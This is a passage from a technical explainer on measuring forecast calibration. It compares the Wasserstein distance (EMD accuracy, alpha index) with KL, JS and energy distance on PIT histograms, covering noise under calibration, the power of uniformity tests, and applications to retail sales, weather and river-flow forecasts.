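Mathematicians call a bound of this type a transport inequality. For small departures it follows from the formula of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, in which W1 is the largest difference between the two averages of a function f that never changes faster than its argument. For the density 1 + εh, this difference is ε∫fh. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is at most

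ε × √(Var f) × √(∫h²)

where Var f is the variance of f(u) when u is uniform. A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Since f never changes faster than u, the variance of f(u) is at most the variance of u, which is 1/12. So W1² is at most ε²∫h²/12, and this is one sixth of the KL divergence.

The general proof compares P with a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(λf), for some positive λ. The KL divergence from P to this distribution cannot be negative, and rearranging that fact gives

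λ(E_P f − E_U f) ≤ KL(P‖U) + log E_U exp(λ(f − E_U f))

The last term is largest when f(u) = u, where it is at most λ²/24. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(24 KL), which minimizes the right-hand side, gives the bound.

The tilted histogram has a KL divergence of 0.0423, so its W1 can be at most 0.0840. Its W1 is 0.0825, or 98% of that limit. With a tenth of the tilt, W1 is 99.5% of the limit. If the density is perfectly straight, W1 approaches the limit as the tilt shrinks, so a straight tilt has the largest W1 of all small faults with the same KL divergence. The U-shaped histogram reaches 49% of its limit, and the alternating one 15%.

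By the same inequality, the KL divergence is at least 6 × W1², so a small KL divergence guarantees a small W1. For example, if W1 is 0.05, the KL divergence of the PIT values must be at least 0.015 nats. W1 doesn't set a maximum for the KL divergence, because with enough waves or a narrow enough spike, W1 can be tiny while the KL divergence is large.

### What chance alone produces

Even a calibrated forecaster's histogram is uneven, because the number of outcomes in each bar is random. *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) gives this as the reason for applying a formal test to rank histograms, which are the ensemble forecast equivalent of calibration histograms.

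For W1, one can calculate the average effect of chance from the CDF. With n independent PIT values from a calibrated forecaster, the share that falls below t has mean t and variance t(1 − t)/n. In large samples this share is approximately normal, and the average absolute deviation of a normal quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average W1 is therefore

√(2/π) × (1/√n) × ∫₀¹ √(t(1 − t)) dt

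The curve √(t(1 − t)) is a half circle of radius 1/2, with area π/8. The result is √(2π)/8 × 1/√n, or 0.313/√n.

As n grows, the gap between the CDFs, multiplied by √n, approaches a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at 0. *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* (2007) gives a formula for every moment of the area under the curve's absolute value. It credits Cifarelli and Shepp with independently finding the transform behind the formula. The first moment is the 0.313 above, and the first two give W1 a standard deviation of 0.136/√n. W1 exceeds 0.58/√n in about one sample in twenty.

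The energy distance is simpler. Its average is twice the integral of t(1 − t)/n, which is 1/(3n). For the KL divergence, chance adds the (K − 1)/(2n) given earlier, and for the JS divergence a quarter of that. With ten bins:

| Measure | Average under calibration | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.313/√n | 0.0313 | 0.0099 | 0.0031 |
| KL | (K − 1)/(2n) | 0.0450 | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |
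| JS | (K − 1)/(8n) | 0.0113 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| Energy distance | 1/(3n) | 0.0033 | 0.00033 | 0.000033 |

The noise in W1 falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts, while the noise in the other three measures falls as 1/n. This cancels the advantage that W1 appears to have from being linear in the size of the fault. The W1 of the tilted histogram is 2.6 times the average noise with 100 forecasts, and also with a tenth of the tilt and 10,000 forecasts. The KL divergence is 0.9 times its average noise in both cases. If a fault shrinks tenfold, all four measures need a hundred times as many forecasts to detect it.

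The scores tutorial offers a check on these averages. For its calibrated forecaster, with 10,000 simulated cases, it prints the area between the CDFs, the heights of 20 bars and the mean PIT value. The bars are enough to calculate the other three measures:

| Measure | Expected from chance | In the tutorial's sample |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.0031 | 0.0037 |
| KL, 20 bins | 0.00095 | 0.00098 |
| JS, 20 bins | 0.00024 | 0.00025 |
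| Energy distance | 0.000033 | 0.000035 |

All four measures are close to what we would expect by chance. W1 is less than half a standard deviation above its average. The mean PIT value is 0.5037, so a slight accidental tilt accounts for nearly all of this sample's W1.

When the forecasts are miscalibrated, chance still adds roughly (K − 1)/(2n) to the KL divergence and 1/(3n) to the energy distance, so one can subtract these amounts to estimate the true values. Subtracting 0.313/√n from W1 would be a mistake, because noise inflates W1 only where the true gap between the CDFs is small. With 1,000 forecasts from the tilted distribution, the gap is much larger than the noise almost everywhere, so chance increases it about as often as it reduces it, and the average W1 stays at about 0.083.

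All these figures assume independent forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would have an average W1 of 0.0095 over the 1,095 test days that Brettin and Zanna require of a weather station if the days were independent, but warm days tend to come in runs. Similarly, one hot Saturday can raise ice cream sales in every shop of a retail chain. If the PIT values came in groups of ten identical ones, the average W1 from chance would be about three times what the formula gives.

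People are not very good at allowing for chance when they judge a histogram by eye. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, asked more than 15 statisticians to label 432 artificial histograms as uniform or not. A simple rule that rejects a histogram if the average squared relative deviation of its bars exceeds 0.1 matched their labels 80% of the time. When the histogram is nearly flat, this threshold corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.05. With 100 forecasts, chance alone produces a KL divergence of 0.045 on average in ten bins, and Heinrich calculates that a person using more than nine bins would reject over a third of calibrated forecasters. The tilted histogram would pass, because its average squared relative deviation is only 0.0825. Heinrich acknowledges that the rule ignores characteristic shapes such as slopes and U's, which an experienced forecaster would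 probably recognise.

### Which faults stand out from the noise

To see why the measures differ in their power to detect faults, it helps to split the density into half-waves:

1 + a₁√2 cos(πu) + a₂√2 cos(2πu) + a₃√2 cos(3πu) + …

The first half-wave is a slope (bias), the second is a U or a hump (an error of width), and the later ones are finer and finer ripples. In these terms,

KL ≈ ½ (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

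energy distance = (2/π²) (a₁² + a₂²/4 + a₃²/9 + …)

Under calibration, chance gives each a² an average of 1/n. A ten-bin histogram has nine half-waves, and all of them contribute equally to the noise in the KL divergence, so a real slope has to stand out against the noise from all nine. In the energy distance, 61% of the noise comes from the first half-wave, and the ripples contribute little.

To compare the measures, we can divide the increase a fault causes in each one by that measure's standard deviation under calibration. On this scale, with ten bins, a slope raises the energy distance 2.9 times as much as the KL divergence. The factor is 0.7 for a U or a hump and 0.3 for three half-waves. W1 has no such simple formula, but it depends on the same gap between the CDFs and behaves much like the energy distance.

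Power studies, which measure how often a test detects a given fault, agree with this calculation. Lemeshko, Blinov and Lemeshko (2016) simulated more than 30 tests of uniformity in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Uniformity of Probability Distribution Law*. Three of those tests correspond to the measures here. Frosini's statistic is approximately √n × W1, calculated from the sorted values. The Cramér-von Mises statistic represents the energy distance, as before, and Pearson's chi-squared statistic represents the KL and JS divergences of a nearly flat histogram.

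The study used three beta distributions as faults. The table gives their exact W1 and KL divergence from uniform, followed by the share of samples in which each test detected the fault, with 100 observations and a 10% risk of a false alarm:

| Fault | W1 | KL | Frosini | Cramér-von Mises | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes down, beta(0.8, 1) | 0.056 | 0.027 | 60.3% | 59.5% | 44.8% |
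| Slopes up, beta(1.1, 0.9) | 0.050 | 0.017 | 52.2% | 50.7% | 37.4% |
| Hump, beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.038 | 0.048 | 38.4% | 35.8% | 59.3% |

Frosini's test needs fewer observations to detect faults with a larger W1, and the chi-squared test needs fewer for faults with a larger KL divergence. W1 and the energy distance perform almost equally well as test statistics, as expected, since both depend on the gap between the histogram's cumulative distribution and the uniform one. Detecting the upward slope 90% of the time takes about 300 observations with Frosini's test and 435 with the chi-squared test. Detecting the hump as often takes about 264 with Frosini's test and 210 with the chi-squared test.

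Lemeshko and colleagues find that, with few observations and at strict significance levels, tests based on W1 and the energy distance can reject uniformity even less often for the hump than for a truly uniform sample. This is probably because forecasts that are too wide leave few PIT values near 0 and 1, so the CDF varies less from sample to sample than it would under calibration. A very small W1 from ten or twenty forecasts may therefore come from forecasts that are too wide.

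Rayner and Rayner (2001), in *Power of the Neyman Smooth Tests for the Uniform Distribution*, tested finer patterns. They drew samples of 25 from a density with sine waves that run from 0 to 2, and allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm. They didn't include W1 or the energy distance, but they did include the Anderson-Darling test, the tail-weighted relative of the energy distance:

| Waves | Anderson-Darling | Chi-squared, 5 bins | Chi-squared, 10 bins | Chi-squared, 20 bins |
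|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 52.5% | 48.0% |

This is the wavy density from the earlier sections, and its KL divergence is the same in every row. The Anderson-Darling test nevertheless loses most of its power between one wave and three, while the chi-squared test with ten bins loses only a quarter. Five bins are too coarse for three waves, and 20 bins add more noise than their finer resolution makes up for here. Rayner and Rayner recommend between five and ten bins for a chi-squared test meant to detect a broad range of faults. They studied samples of only 25, so forecasters with thousands of PIT values can probably use more bins.

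Averaging the gap between the CDFs also seems to work better than taking the largest gap, as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does. Frosini's test has more power than Kolmogorov's for all three faults in the study by Lemeshko and colleagues. Kattumannil and Sreedevi (2021), in *A new goodness of fit test for uniform distribution with censored observations*, find the same for samples of 25 that are uniform between 0 and 1.2, with 46% power against 32%. Their example has little relevance to calibration, however, because PIT values never exceed 1, and a single value above 1 would rule out uniformity between 0 and 1 without a test.

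*Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests* and *A new class of binning free, multivariate goodness-of-fit tests* both mix uniform samples with various other distributions, and both conclude that no test is best for every distortion. The second reports that "energy tests" are quite powerful whatever the distortion. These tests replace the plain distance between points with logarithmic or Gaussian functions, which give more weight to fine detail, so the result does not carry over to the energy distance used here, which is weak for humps and ripples.

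If the main aim is to detect bias and errors of width, the two-component Neyman-Barton test does better than any of the four measures. It adds the squares of two standardised quantities, one based on how far the mean PIT value is from 1/2 and the other on how far the average squared distance from 1/2 is from 1/12. In the simulations by Lemeshko and colleagues, it detects the hump 83.7% of the time, more than twice as often as Frosini's test. It detects the downward slope 59.7% of the time, almost as often as Frosini's test, and the upward slope 44.7% of the time, somewhat less often than Frosini's. It gains this power by being insensitive to almost everything else about the histogram, including the alternating pattern.

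## Turning the Wasserstein distance into an accuracy score

To turn W1 into a score with 1 as the best value and 0 as the worst, one needs to know how large it can get. Wick and colleagues give the maximum as 0.5 and define

accuracy = 1 − 2 × EMD

where EMD is another name for W1. They call the result EMD accuracy. Others had used the same rescaling before them, under different names.

### Why the largest distance is one half

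Suppose every PIT value equals the same number a. Making the distribution uniform means spreading this pile evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so W1 is the average distance from a to a uniformly distributed point:

W1 = ∫₀¹ |a − u| du = (a² + (1 − a)²)/2

This is 1/4 when the pile is in the middle. It grows towards either end and reaches 1/2 when a is 0 or 1.

Every other distribution is a mixture of such piles, and W1 is convex, so the W1 of a mixture is at most the average W1 of its parts. This follows from the area formula, because the CDF of a mixture is the average of its parts' CDFs. Its gap from the diagonal is therefore the average of their gaps, and gaps with opposite signs partly cancel. Since no pile is more than 1/2 from uniform, no mixture is either.

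The distance is 1/2 only if the PIT values are all at 0 or all at 1. If half are at 0 and half at 1, the distance is 1/4, because each group only has to spread over the nearer half of the interval.

### The score as an average coverage error

The CDF of the PIT values at t is the share of outcomes at or below the forecasts' t-quantile. If 86% of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 90th percentile, this CDF differs from the uniform CDF by 4 percentage points at 0.9, which is the coverage error at that percentile. W1 is the average coverage error over all percentiles, and EMD accuracy is 1 minus twice that average. The tilted histogram has an average error of 8.25 percentage points, so its EMD accuracy is 0.835.

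A single percentile can be much further off than the average. Suppose the CDF is too high by d at some point. It never decreases, so the diagonal needs a further distance d to catch up with it, and the area between them contains at least a triangle of area d²/2. If the CDF is too low, there is a similar triangle to the left of the point. So d² is at most 2 × W1, and

largest coverage error ≤ √(1 − accuracy)

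A score of 0.99 therefore guarantees only that no percentile is off by more than 10 points.

### Why bad forecasts rarely score near 0

If half of the outcomes fall below the forecast median, half of the PIT values lie between 0 and 0.5. We can then flatten the histogram without moving any probability across the middle. Within each half, probability has to move at most half as far on average as it might across the full interval, so the upper bound on W1 falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the score is at least 0.5.

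Every symmetric histogram meets this condition, so forecasts with the right median never score below 0.5, however wrong their width is, and only biased forecasts can score lower. A histogram with half of its PIT values at each end scores exactly 0.5.

The bins also set a minimum. If all the outcomes fall in the first of N bins, a histogram treats them as already spread over 1/N of the interval. The EMD is then (N − 1)/(2N), and the lowest possible score is 1/N, or 0.1 with ten bins. Dividing the EMD by this smaller maximum would bring the minimum back to 0, but it would make the score depend more on the number of bins:

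| Tilted histogram | 5 bins | 10 bins | Without bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2 × EMD | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| 1 − EMD / largest EMD for N bins | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.833 |

The original formula seems the better choice, since few forecasters need to distinguish a score of 0.1 from 0.

Calculating W1 from the sorted PIT values avoids this minimum but can make EMD accuracy slightly negative. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), which adds W1 to a model's training loss as a penalty, estimates it by comparing the i-th smallest of n PIT values with i/n. If every PIT value is 0, this estimate is slightly more than 1/2, and EMD accuracy is −1/n. Comparing with (i − ½)/n instead gives an accuracy of exactly 0.

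### What a score means for normal forecasts

Normal forecasts make it easier to judge whether a score of, say, 0.85 is good. Suppose the forecasts have the right width but are b standard deviations too low. Measured from the forecast mean in standard deviations, the outcome is Z + b, where Z is a standard normal draw. Its PIT value is Φ(Z + b), the probability that a second, independent draw Z′ is at most Z + b. The average PIT value is therefore the probability that Z′ − Z is at most b. This difference is normal with variance 2, so the average is Φ(b/√2). Because the bias moves all the probability in the same direction, W1 is the distance of this average from 1/2:

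W1 = Φ(b/√2) − 1/2

Now suppose the forecasts have the right mean, but the true standard deviation is a times the forecast's. The PIT value is Φ(aZ). When Z is positive, the distance of the PIT value from 1/2 is the probability that Z′ lies between 0 and aZ. If we plot Z and Z′ as the coordinates of a point, this condition describes a wedge between the horizontal axis and a line with slope a. Two independent standard normal draws are equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability of the wedge is its angle divided by a full turn, arctan(a)/(2π). Negative values of Z contribute the same amount, which makes the average distance from 1/2 equal to arctan(a)/π. Calibrated forecasts have an average distance of 1/4, and the shortcut for symmetric histograms gives

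W1 = |arctan(a)/π − 1/4|

The table adds the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasts' 80% interval:

| Fault | EMD accuracy | Outcomes inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.1 standard deviations | 0.94 | 80% |
| Bias of 0.3 | 0.83 | 78% |
| Bias of 0.5 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Bias of 1 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Bias of 2 | 0.16 | 24% |
| Too narrow by a factor of 1.1 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Too narrow by a factor of 1.3 | 0.92 | 68% |
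| Too narrow by a factor of 1.5 | 0.87 | 61% |
| Too narrow by a factor of 2 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Too narrow by a factor of 3 | 0.70 | 33% |
| Too narrow by a factor of 10 | 0.56 | 10% |

Forecasts that are too wide by a given factor get the same score as forecasts that are too narrow by that factor, because arctan(a) and arctan(1/a) are equally far from π/4. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations lowers the score by about 0.056, and a 10% error in width lowers it by about 0.03.

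Errors of width lower the score only modestly. Forecasts that are half as wide as they should be still score 0.80, although their 80% intervals miss more than half of the outcomes. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations gives almost the same score but hardly affects the coverage of the interval. Anyone who mainly uses prediction intervals should report their coverage as well as the score.

The table covers one fault at a time, and the effects of two faults on the score are not additive. Forecasts that are too low by 0.3 true standard deviations and too wide by a factor of 1.3 score 0.85, slightly more than the 0.83 for the bias alone, because the extra width moves PIT values from the crowded upper end of the histogram towards the middle.

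### The score of a calibrated forecaster

Because of chance, even calibrated forecasts almost never score 1. Doubling the average W1 from the previous section gives an expected score of about 1 − 0.627/√n for n independent forecasts:

| Forecasts | Expected score if calibrated | 5% of calibrated forecasters score below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| 10,000 | 0.994 | 0.988 |

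The number of forecasts matters most when comparing groups of different sizes. If a retailer ranks its shops by EMD accuracy, a shop with 100 forecasts will usually rank below one with 10,000 even if both are perfectly calibrated. It makes sense to report each score beside the score expected under perfect calibration with the same number of forecasts, much as Brettin and Zanna compare their measure of unevenness with the value expected by chance. A score of 0.93 gives no reason for concern if the expected score is 0.94, but is clear evidence of miscalibration if the expected score is 0.994.

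As before, n counts only independent forecasts. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) reports W1 without rescaling it and pools PIT values across the locations in a weather model's output. Thousands of these grid points may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

Chance also affects the scores of miscalibrated forecasters. Cohen, Tegnér and Wiesel (2019), in *Bounding Quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure*, look for the distribution on [0,1] whose samples differ most from it in W1. In large samples, it is a mixture of the uniform distribution and equal piles at 0 and 1, with the piles making up nearly all of the mixture at high confidence levels. For two equal piles alone, 95% of samples are within 0.98/√n of the true distribution. By the triangle inequality, the measured W1 differs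 from its long-run value by no more than this, so the score is within about 1.96/√n of its long-run value at least 95% of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, the margin is 0.06.

This margin is for the worst case. For the tilted histogram, W1 depends only on the mean PIT value, so the usual standard error of a mean gives a margin of 0.034.

### Walmart sales

Wick and colleagues apply the score to Walmart sales data from a public forecasting competition. They use 100 food products in ten stores, train their models on data from 2013 to 2015, and test them on data from 1 January to 22 May 2016. Each forecast is for the sales of one product in one store, two days ahead.

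They compare Poisson and negative binomial forecast distributions with the same means. The means come from Cyclic Boosting, a machine-learning method that multiplies together one factor for each influence, such as the day of the week or a promotion. A Poisson distribution is fully determined by its mean, μ, which is also its variance. A negative binomial distribution has the larger variance μ + μ²/r, and a second Cyclic Boosting model estimates r for each product, store and day.

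The negative binomial forecasts score 0.967 and the Poisson forecasts 0.850. Their means are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the shape and width of the distributions. A measure that uses only the means, such as the average squared error, would give both the same score.

The Poisson histogram's score of 0.850 is worse than it looks. The histogram has the U shape of forecasts that are too narrow, and a pure error of width can't lower the score below 0.5, so these forecasts are 30% of the way from a perfect score of 1 to the worst possible result. Normal forecasts with the same score would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6, and their 80% intervals would contain only 57% of outcomes.

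The paper's other results allow a rough check on this factor. If the Poisson forecasts were correct, their average squared error would equal the average number of sales, 3.28. The actual error is 10.09, about three times as large, which suggests the forecasts are too narrow by a factor of about 1.75. Fast-selling products dominate the squared error, so exact agreement is unlikely.

The negative binomial score of 0.967 corresponds to an average coverage error of 1.65 percentage points, or to normal forecasts whose width is wrong by 11%. With 143,000 independent forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would score 0.998 on average. These forecasts are not independent, because sales on the same day share the same holidays and often similar weather. But a calibrated forecaster would typically score as low as 0.967 by chance only if the data were equivalent to about 360 independent forecasts, which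 seems too few for a thousand combinations of product and store over 143 days.

The histogram also shows specific faults in the negative binomial forecasts, which leave too many PIT values in the first and last bins. Wick and colleagues attribute the excess near 0 mainly to days without sales, which are slightly more common than forecast. The excess near 1 comes mostly from products that sell less than one item per day on average. When they leave out forecasts with a mean below 1, the spike near 1 shrinks, and the remaining histogram suggests that some forecasts are slightly too wide.

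Spikes like these have little effect on the score. Suppose that 1% of PIT values equal 0, another 1% equal 1, and the rest are uniform. Flattening the histogram moves 2% of the probability an average distance of 0.25, so W1 is 0.005 and the score is 0.99. Yet demand exceeds the forecasts' 99th percentile about twice as often as it should, as the insurer's losses did in the earlier example.

For a retailer, one percentile may matter much more than the others. Wick and colleagues describe the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order stock before it knows demand. If losing a sale costs nine times as much as having an item left over, the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. The shop then needs to know whether 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 90th percentile, but a score of 0.967 only guarantees that the true share is within 18 percentage points of 90%.

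Wick and colleagues therefore also plot the share of outcomes below several percentiles, separately for each weekday and for different levels of predicted sales. These plots show problems that are not visible in the overall score. The negative binomial forecasts are too high on Sundays, too wide when the predicted mean is around 30, and too low when it is above 80.

### Scores from the other measures

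One can also rescale the other three measures to lie between 0 and 1. The table applies the most obvious formulas to the example histograms and to a ten-bin histogram with every outcome in the first or last bin:

| Score | Tilted | U-shaped | Alternating | All in one end bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2 × W1 | 0.835 | 0.917 | 0.975 | 0.10 |
| 1 − KL / log 10 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 |
| 1 − JS / log 2 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.24 |
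| 1 − 1.5 × energy distance | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.19 |
| 1 − √(1.5 × energy distance) | 0.843 | 0.920 | 0.971 | 0.10 |

The KL, JS and energy distance scores are above 0.97 even for the tilted histogram unless we take the root of the rescaled measure. Taking the root lowers the KL score to 0.864 and the JS score to 0.875, but each score is still the same for all three example histograms. The KL score is also 0 both when all the outcomes fall in one end bin, which means extreme bias, and when they all fall in one middle bin, which means the forecasts are far too wide.

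The square root of the energy distance gives almost the same scores as W1, so there is little reason to prefer either. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* cites a finding by Wilks (2018) that tests based on squared CDF differences are often more powerful than tests based on W1. But in the simulations by Lemeshko and colleagues, W1 did slightly better for all three faults. The difference is probably too small to decide which score to use.

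Some forecasters do not rescale. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) measures calibration error as the average squared gap between the CDFs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which is roughly half the energy distance. The tilted histogram has an error of 0.0083 by this measure. Its square root, 0.091, is easier to understand because it means a typical coverage error of about 9 percentage points.

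Real forecasts also show how far the scores can disagree. The documentation of flatness, a software package for testing histograms, contains two years of temperature forecasts for Blagnac in France from five weather centres. After a statistical correction, each forecast consists of 30 simulated temperatures, which gives a histogram with 31 bins and 731 outcomes. The package reports the chi-squared statistic and an entropy index equal to 1 − KL/log 31. The printed counts are enough to calculate EMD accuracy and p-values for the chi-squared test:

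| Centre | EMD accuracy | 1 − KL / log 31 | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.948 | 0.983 | 104.5 | below 0.00000001 |
| India | 0.973 | 0.993 | 36.0 | 0.21 |
| Europe (ECMWF) | 0.958 | 0.984 | 85.1 | below 0.000001 |
| United Kingdom | 0.974 | 0.993 | 35.4 | 0.23 |
| South Korea | 0.982 | 0.989 | 54.2 | 0.004 |
| Expected if calibrated | 0.977 | 0.994 | 30 | |

The Canadian forecasts have an entropy index of 0.983, which is high but below the expected 0.994. Their top bin holds 63 outcomes instead of about 24. Their EMD accuracy is further below the ideal, at 0.948. A calibrated forecaster with 731 independent forecasts would score that low less than 5% of the time.

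The South Korean forecasts have the highest EMD accuracy, higher than a calibrated forecaster would expect, but they fail the chi-squared test. Some of their bars are much too low or too high (one has 11 outcomes and another has 37), but these errors are scattered and largely cancel in the running total. The entropy index ranks these forecasts third. Someone who cares about bias and width would prefer the EMD ranking, although the uneven bars may still be worth investigating.

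Both scores are low when the bias is large. Before the correction, the actual temperature was above all 20 of the Canadian ensemble's simulated temperatures on 573 of the 731 days. The resulting histogram has an EMD accuracy of 0.13 and an entropy index of 0.32.

### Scores and p-values

Forecasters often test for uniformity instead of calculating a score. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), for example, uses four such tests, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-squared tests. A test's p-value is the probability that calibrated forecasts would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It depends on the number of forecasts as well as how miscalibrated they are, so it cannot replace a score.

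Suppose one forecaster has a bias of 0.03 standard deviations and 100,000 independent forecasts. The EMD accuracy is about 0.98, but the mean PIT value is nine standard errors from 1/2, so any sensible test for bias will reject calibration. Another forecaster has only 20 forecasts, with a mean PIT value of 0.584, the average expected from a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. That mean is only 1.3 standard errors from 1/2 (p = 0.19). A reader who saw only the p-values would probably prefer the second forecaster, whose estimated bias is ten times as large.

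EMD accuracy has the opposite weakness. If the second forecaster's PIT values all lean in the same direction, the score is 0.83, which looks much worse than 0.98. But a calibrated forecaster would score only 0.86 on average with 20 forecasts, so the sample is too small to show whether the second forecaster is biased.

Tests can also detect faults that a histogram does not show. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* checks whether successive PIT values are independent, as they should be for one-step-ahead forecasts that use all available information. If forecasts are too low for six months and too high for the next six, the PIT values will be clustered in time even if the histogram for the whole year is nearly flat. Shuffling the days would remove this pattern without changing EMD accuracy.

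## The same quantity under other names in engineering, hydrology and machine learning

Engineers, hydrologists and machine-learning researchers all measure the area between the CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal, which is W1, but each field has its own name for it. Results from different fields are therefore comparable, as long as the formulas really agree. One common version of the miscalibration area, in the last row of this table, does not measure the same thing:

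| Field and name | What it measures | Tilted histogram | U-shaped histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering: area metric with u-pooling | area between the CDFs | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Hydrology: alpha index | 1 − 2 × area | 0.835 | 0.917 |
| Machine learning: probabilistic calibration error, p = 1 | average gap at chosen levels | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Chemistry and materials science: miscalibration area | area between calibration curve and diagonal | 0.083 | 0.041 |
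| The same, from central intervals | area after folding the histogram | 0 | 0.080 |

### The area metric in engineering

*Validation of imprecise probability models* (Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, 2008) discusses how to compare an engineering model's predictions with measurements. It calls this comparison "validation" and uses "calibration" for adjusting a model's parameters to improve the match. An engineer who validates a probabilistic model is therefore doing roughly what a forecaster calls checking calibration.

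Their area metric is W1 between a predicted distribution F and the CDF S of the measurements:

d(F, S) = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

The horizontal axis here is the measured quantity, so the area has physical units. In one example, the measurements are 770, 790, 820 and 865 mm of rain, and the prediction is approximately normal with mean 810 and variance 1,700. Ferson and colleagues report an area of almost 40 mm. A normal distribution with that mean and variance gives only about 12 mm, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

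They prefer this metric for several reasons. Two analysts with the same data get the same answer, because neither has to choose a bin width or any other setting. The area reflects the whole distribution but is not overly sensitive to small discrepancies in the tails, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. If the prediction and the measurement are both single numbers, the area is the difference between them. Engineers can interpret it easily because it has the same units as the predicted quantity. It also has no upper limit, so a prediction that is further off always gets a larger value.

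The formula needs a single predicted distribution, but often each measurement has its own. In that case, Ferson and colleagues replace each measurement X with u = F(X), where F is the predicted CDF for that measurement. Engineers call this step u-pooling, and u is the PIT value. The area between the CDF of the u values and the diagonal is the W1 distance between the calibration histogram and uniform. Pooling can combine different kinds of measurements, such as rainfall and temperature.

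However, pooling removes two of the advantages, because the area no longer has physical units and can no longer exceed 1/2, no matter how far off the predictions are.

To get physical units back, one can convert the u values to a common scale, which Ferson and colleagues suggest choosing to suit the question. Suppose normal forecasts of various widths are all too low by 0.3 of their own standard deviation. On the PIT scale, W1 is 0.084. If we convert each u to the matching quantile of a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2 degrees, the area becomes 0.6 degrees. Ensemble PIT values need some adjustment first because they can be exactly 0 or 1, where a normal distribution has no finite quantile.

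Pooling can also reveal a fault that the unpooled metric misses. Ferson and colleagues describe a weather model that is half a year out of phase and predicts summer temperatures in winter. Its temperature distribution over the whole year may match the observations perfectly, in which case the area is 0. But if the model issues a narrow forecast for each day, the PIT values are near 0 in winter and near 1 in summer, and W1 is close to 1/4.

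### The alpha index in hydrology

Hydrologists use the alpha index, which the scores tutorial credits to a 2010 paper by Renard and colleagues. Ruparell, Hascoet and colleagues (2026), in *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty*, give the formula as

α = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |z_t − t/(n + 1)|

where z₁ to z_n are the PIT values, which one has to sort from smallest to largest. The sum divided by n is the average gap between the sorted values and evenly spaced targets, which is the rank formula for W1. The alpha index is therefore 1 − 2 × W1, or EMD accuracy without bins.

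The only difference from the earlier rank formula is the target, t/(n + 1) instead of (t − ½)/n. The hydrologists' target is the average position of the t-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. The two targets differ by

(n + 1 − 2t) / (2n(n + 1))

This difference is positive for the lower half of the values and negative for the upper half, so the hydrologists' targets sit slightly closer to the centre. Its average size is less than 1/(4n), so the choice of targets changes the index by less than 1/(2n), or 0.0005 with 1,000 forecasts. Even with the three temperature forecasts from the first section, the index is 0.74, compared with 0.73 from the exact area. The hydrologists' targets average exactly 1/2, so the index is 0 when every PIT value is 0 and never becomes negative.

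A reader has to check whether higher or lower values are better. By default, the "alpha score" in the scores library is the area itself, so lower is better, and the library returns a score between 0 and 1 only on request. The tutorial's calibrated forecaster gets 0.0037 by default, which a hydrologist who expected a perfect forecast to score 1 would take for a very poor result, whereas the formula above gives 0.993.

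### River flow in Japan

Ruparell and colleagues used the alpha index to decide how to build ensemble forecasts for a river network. They trained neural networks to predict daily flow at 793 gauges in Japan and tested them on river basins left out of training. A "lumped" model predicts the flow at a gauge directly from conditions averaged over the area upstream. A "distributed" model predicts the runoff from each small catchment, then adds up the water as it moves down the river.

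The distributed model needs a rule for combining ensemble members from different catchments. With random matching, each catchment's member is an independent draw. With quantile matching, every catchment contributes the value at the same probability level, so a member that is high in one catchment is high in all of them. These are the median results over the gauges for one of the two kinds of network they tested:

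| Method | Alpha index | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Accuracy of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumped | 0.74 | 68% | 0.87 |
| Distributed, quantile matching | 0.72 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Distributed, random matching | 0.44 | 29% | 0.84 |

The last column is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, for which 1 is perfect. It doesn't distinguish the two matching rules, since both give the same average flow. The alpha index and the coverage show that random matching makes the ensembles much too narrow, because independent errors cancel when the flows are added. The other kind of network gave the same ranking, with indices of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.51. Ruparell and colleagues conclude that forecasters have to model how uncertainty in different catchments is related, and they treat quantile matching as a diagnostic, not a final solution.

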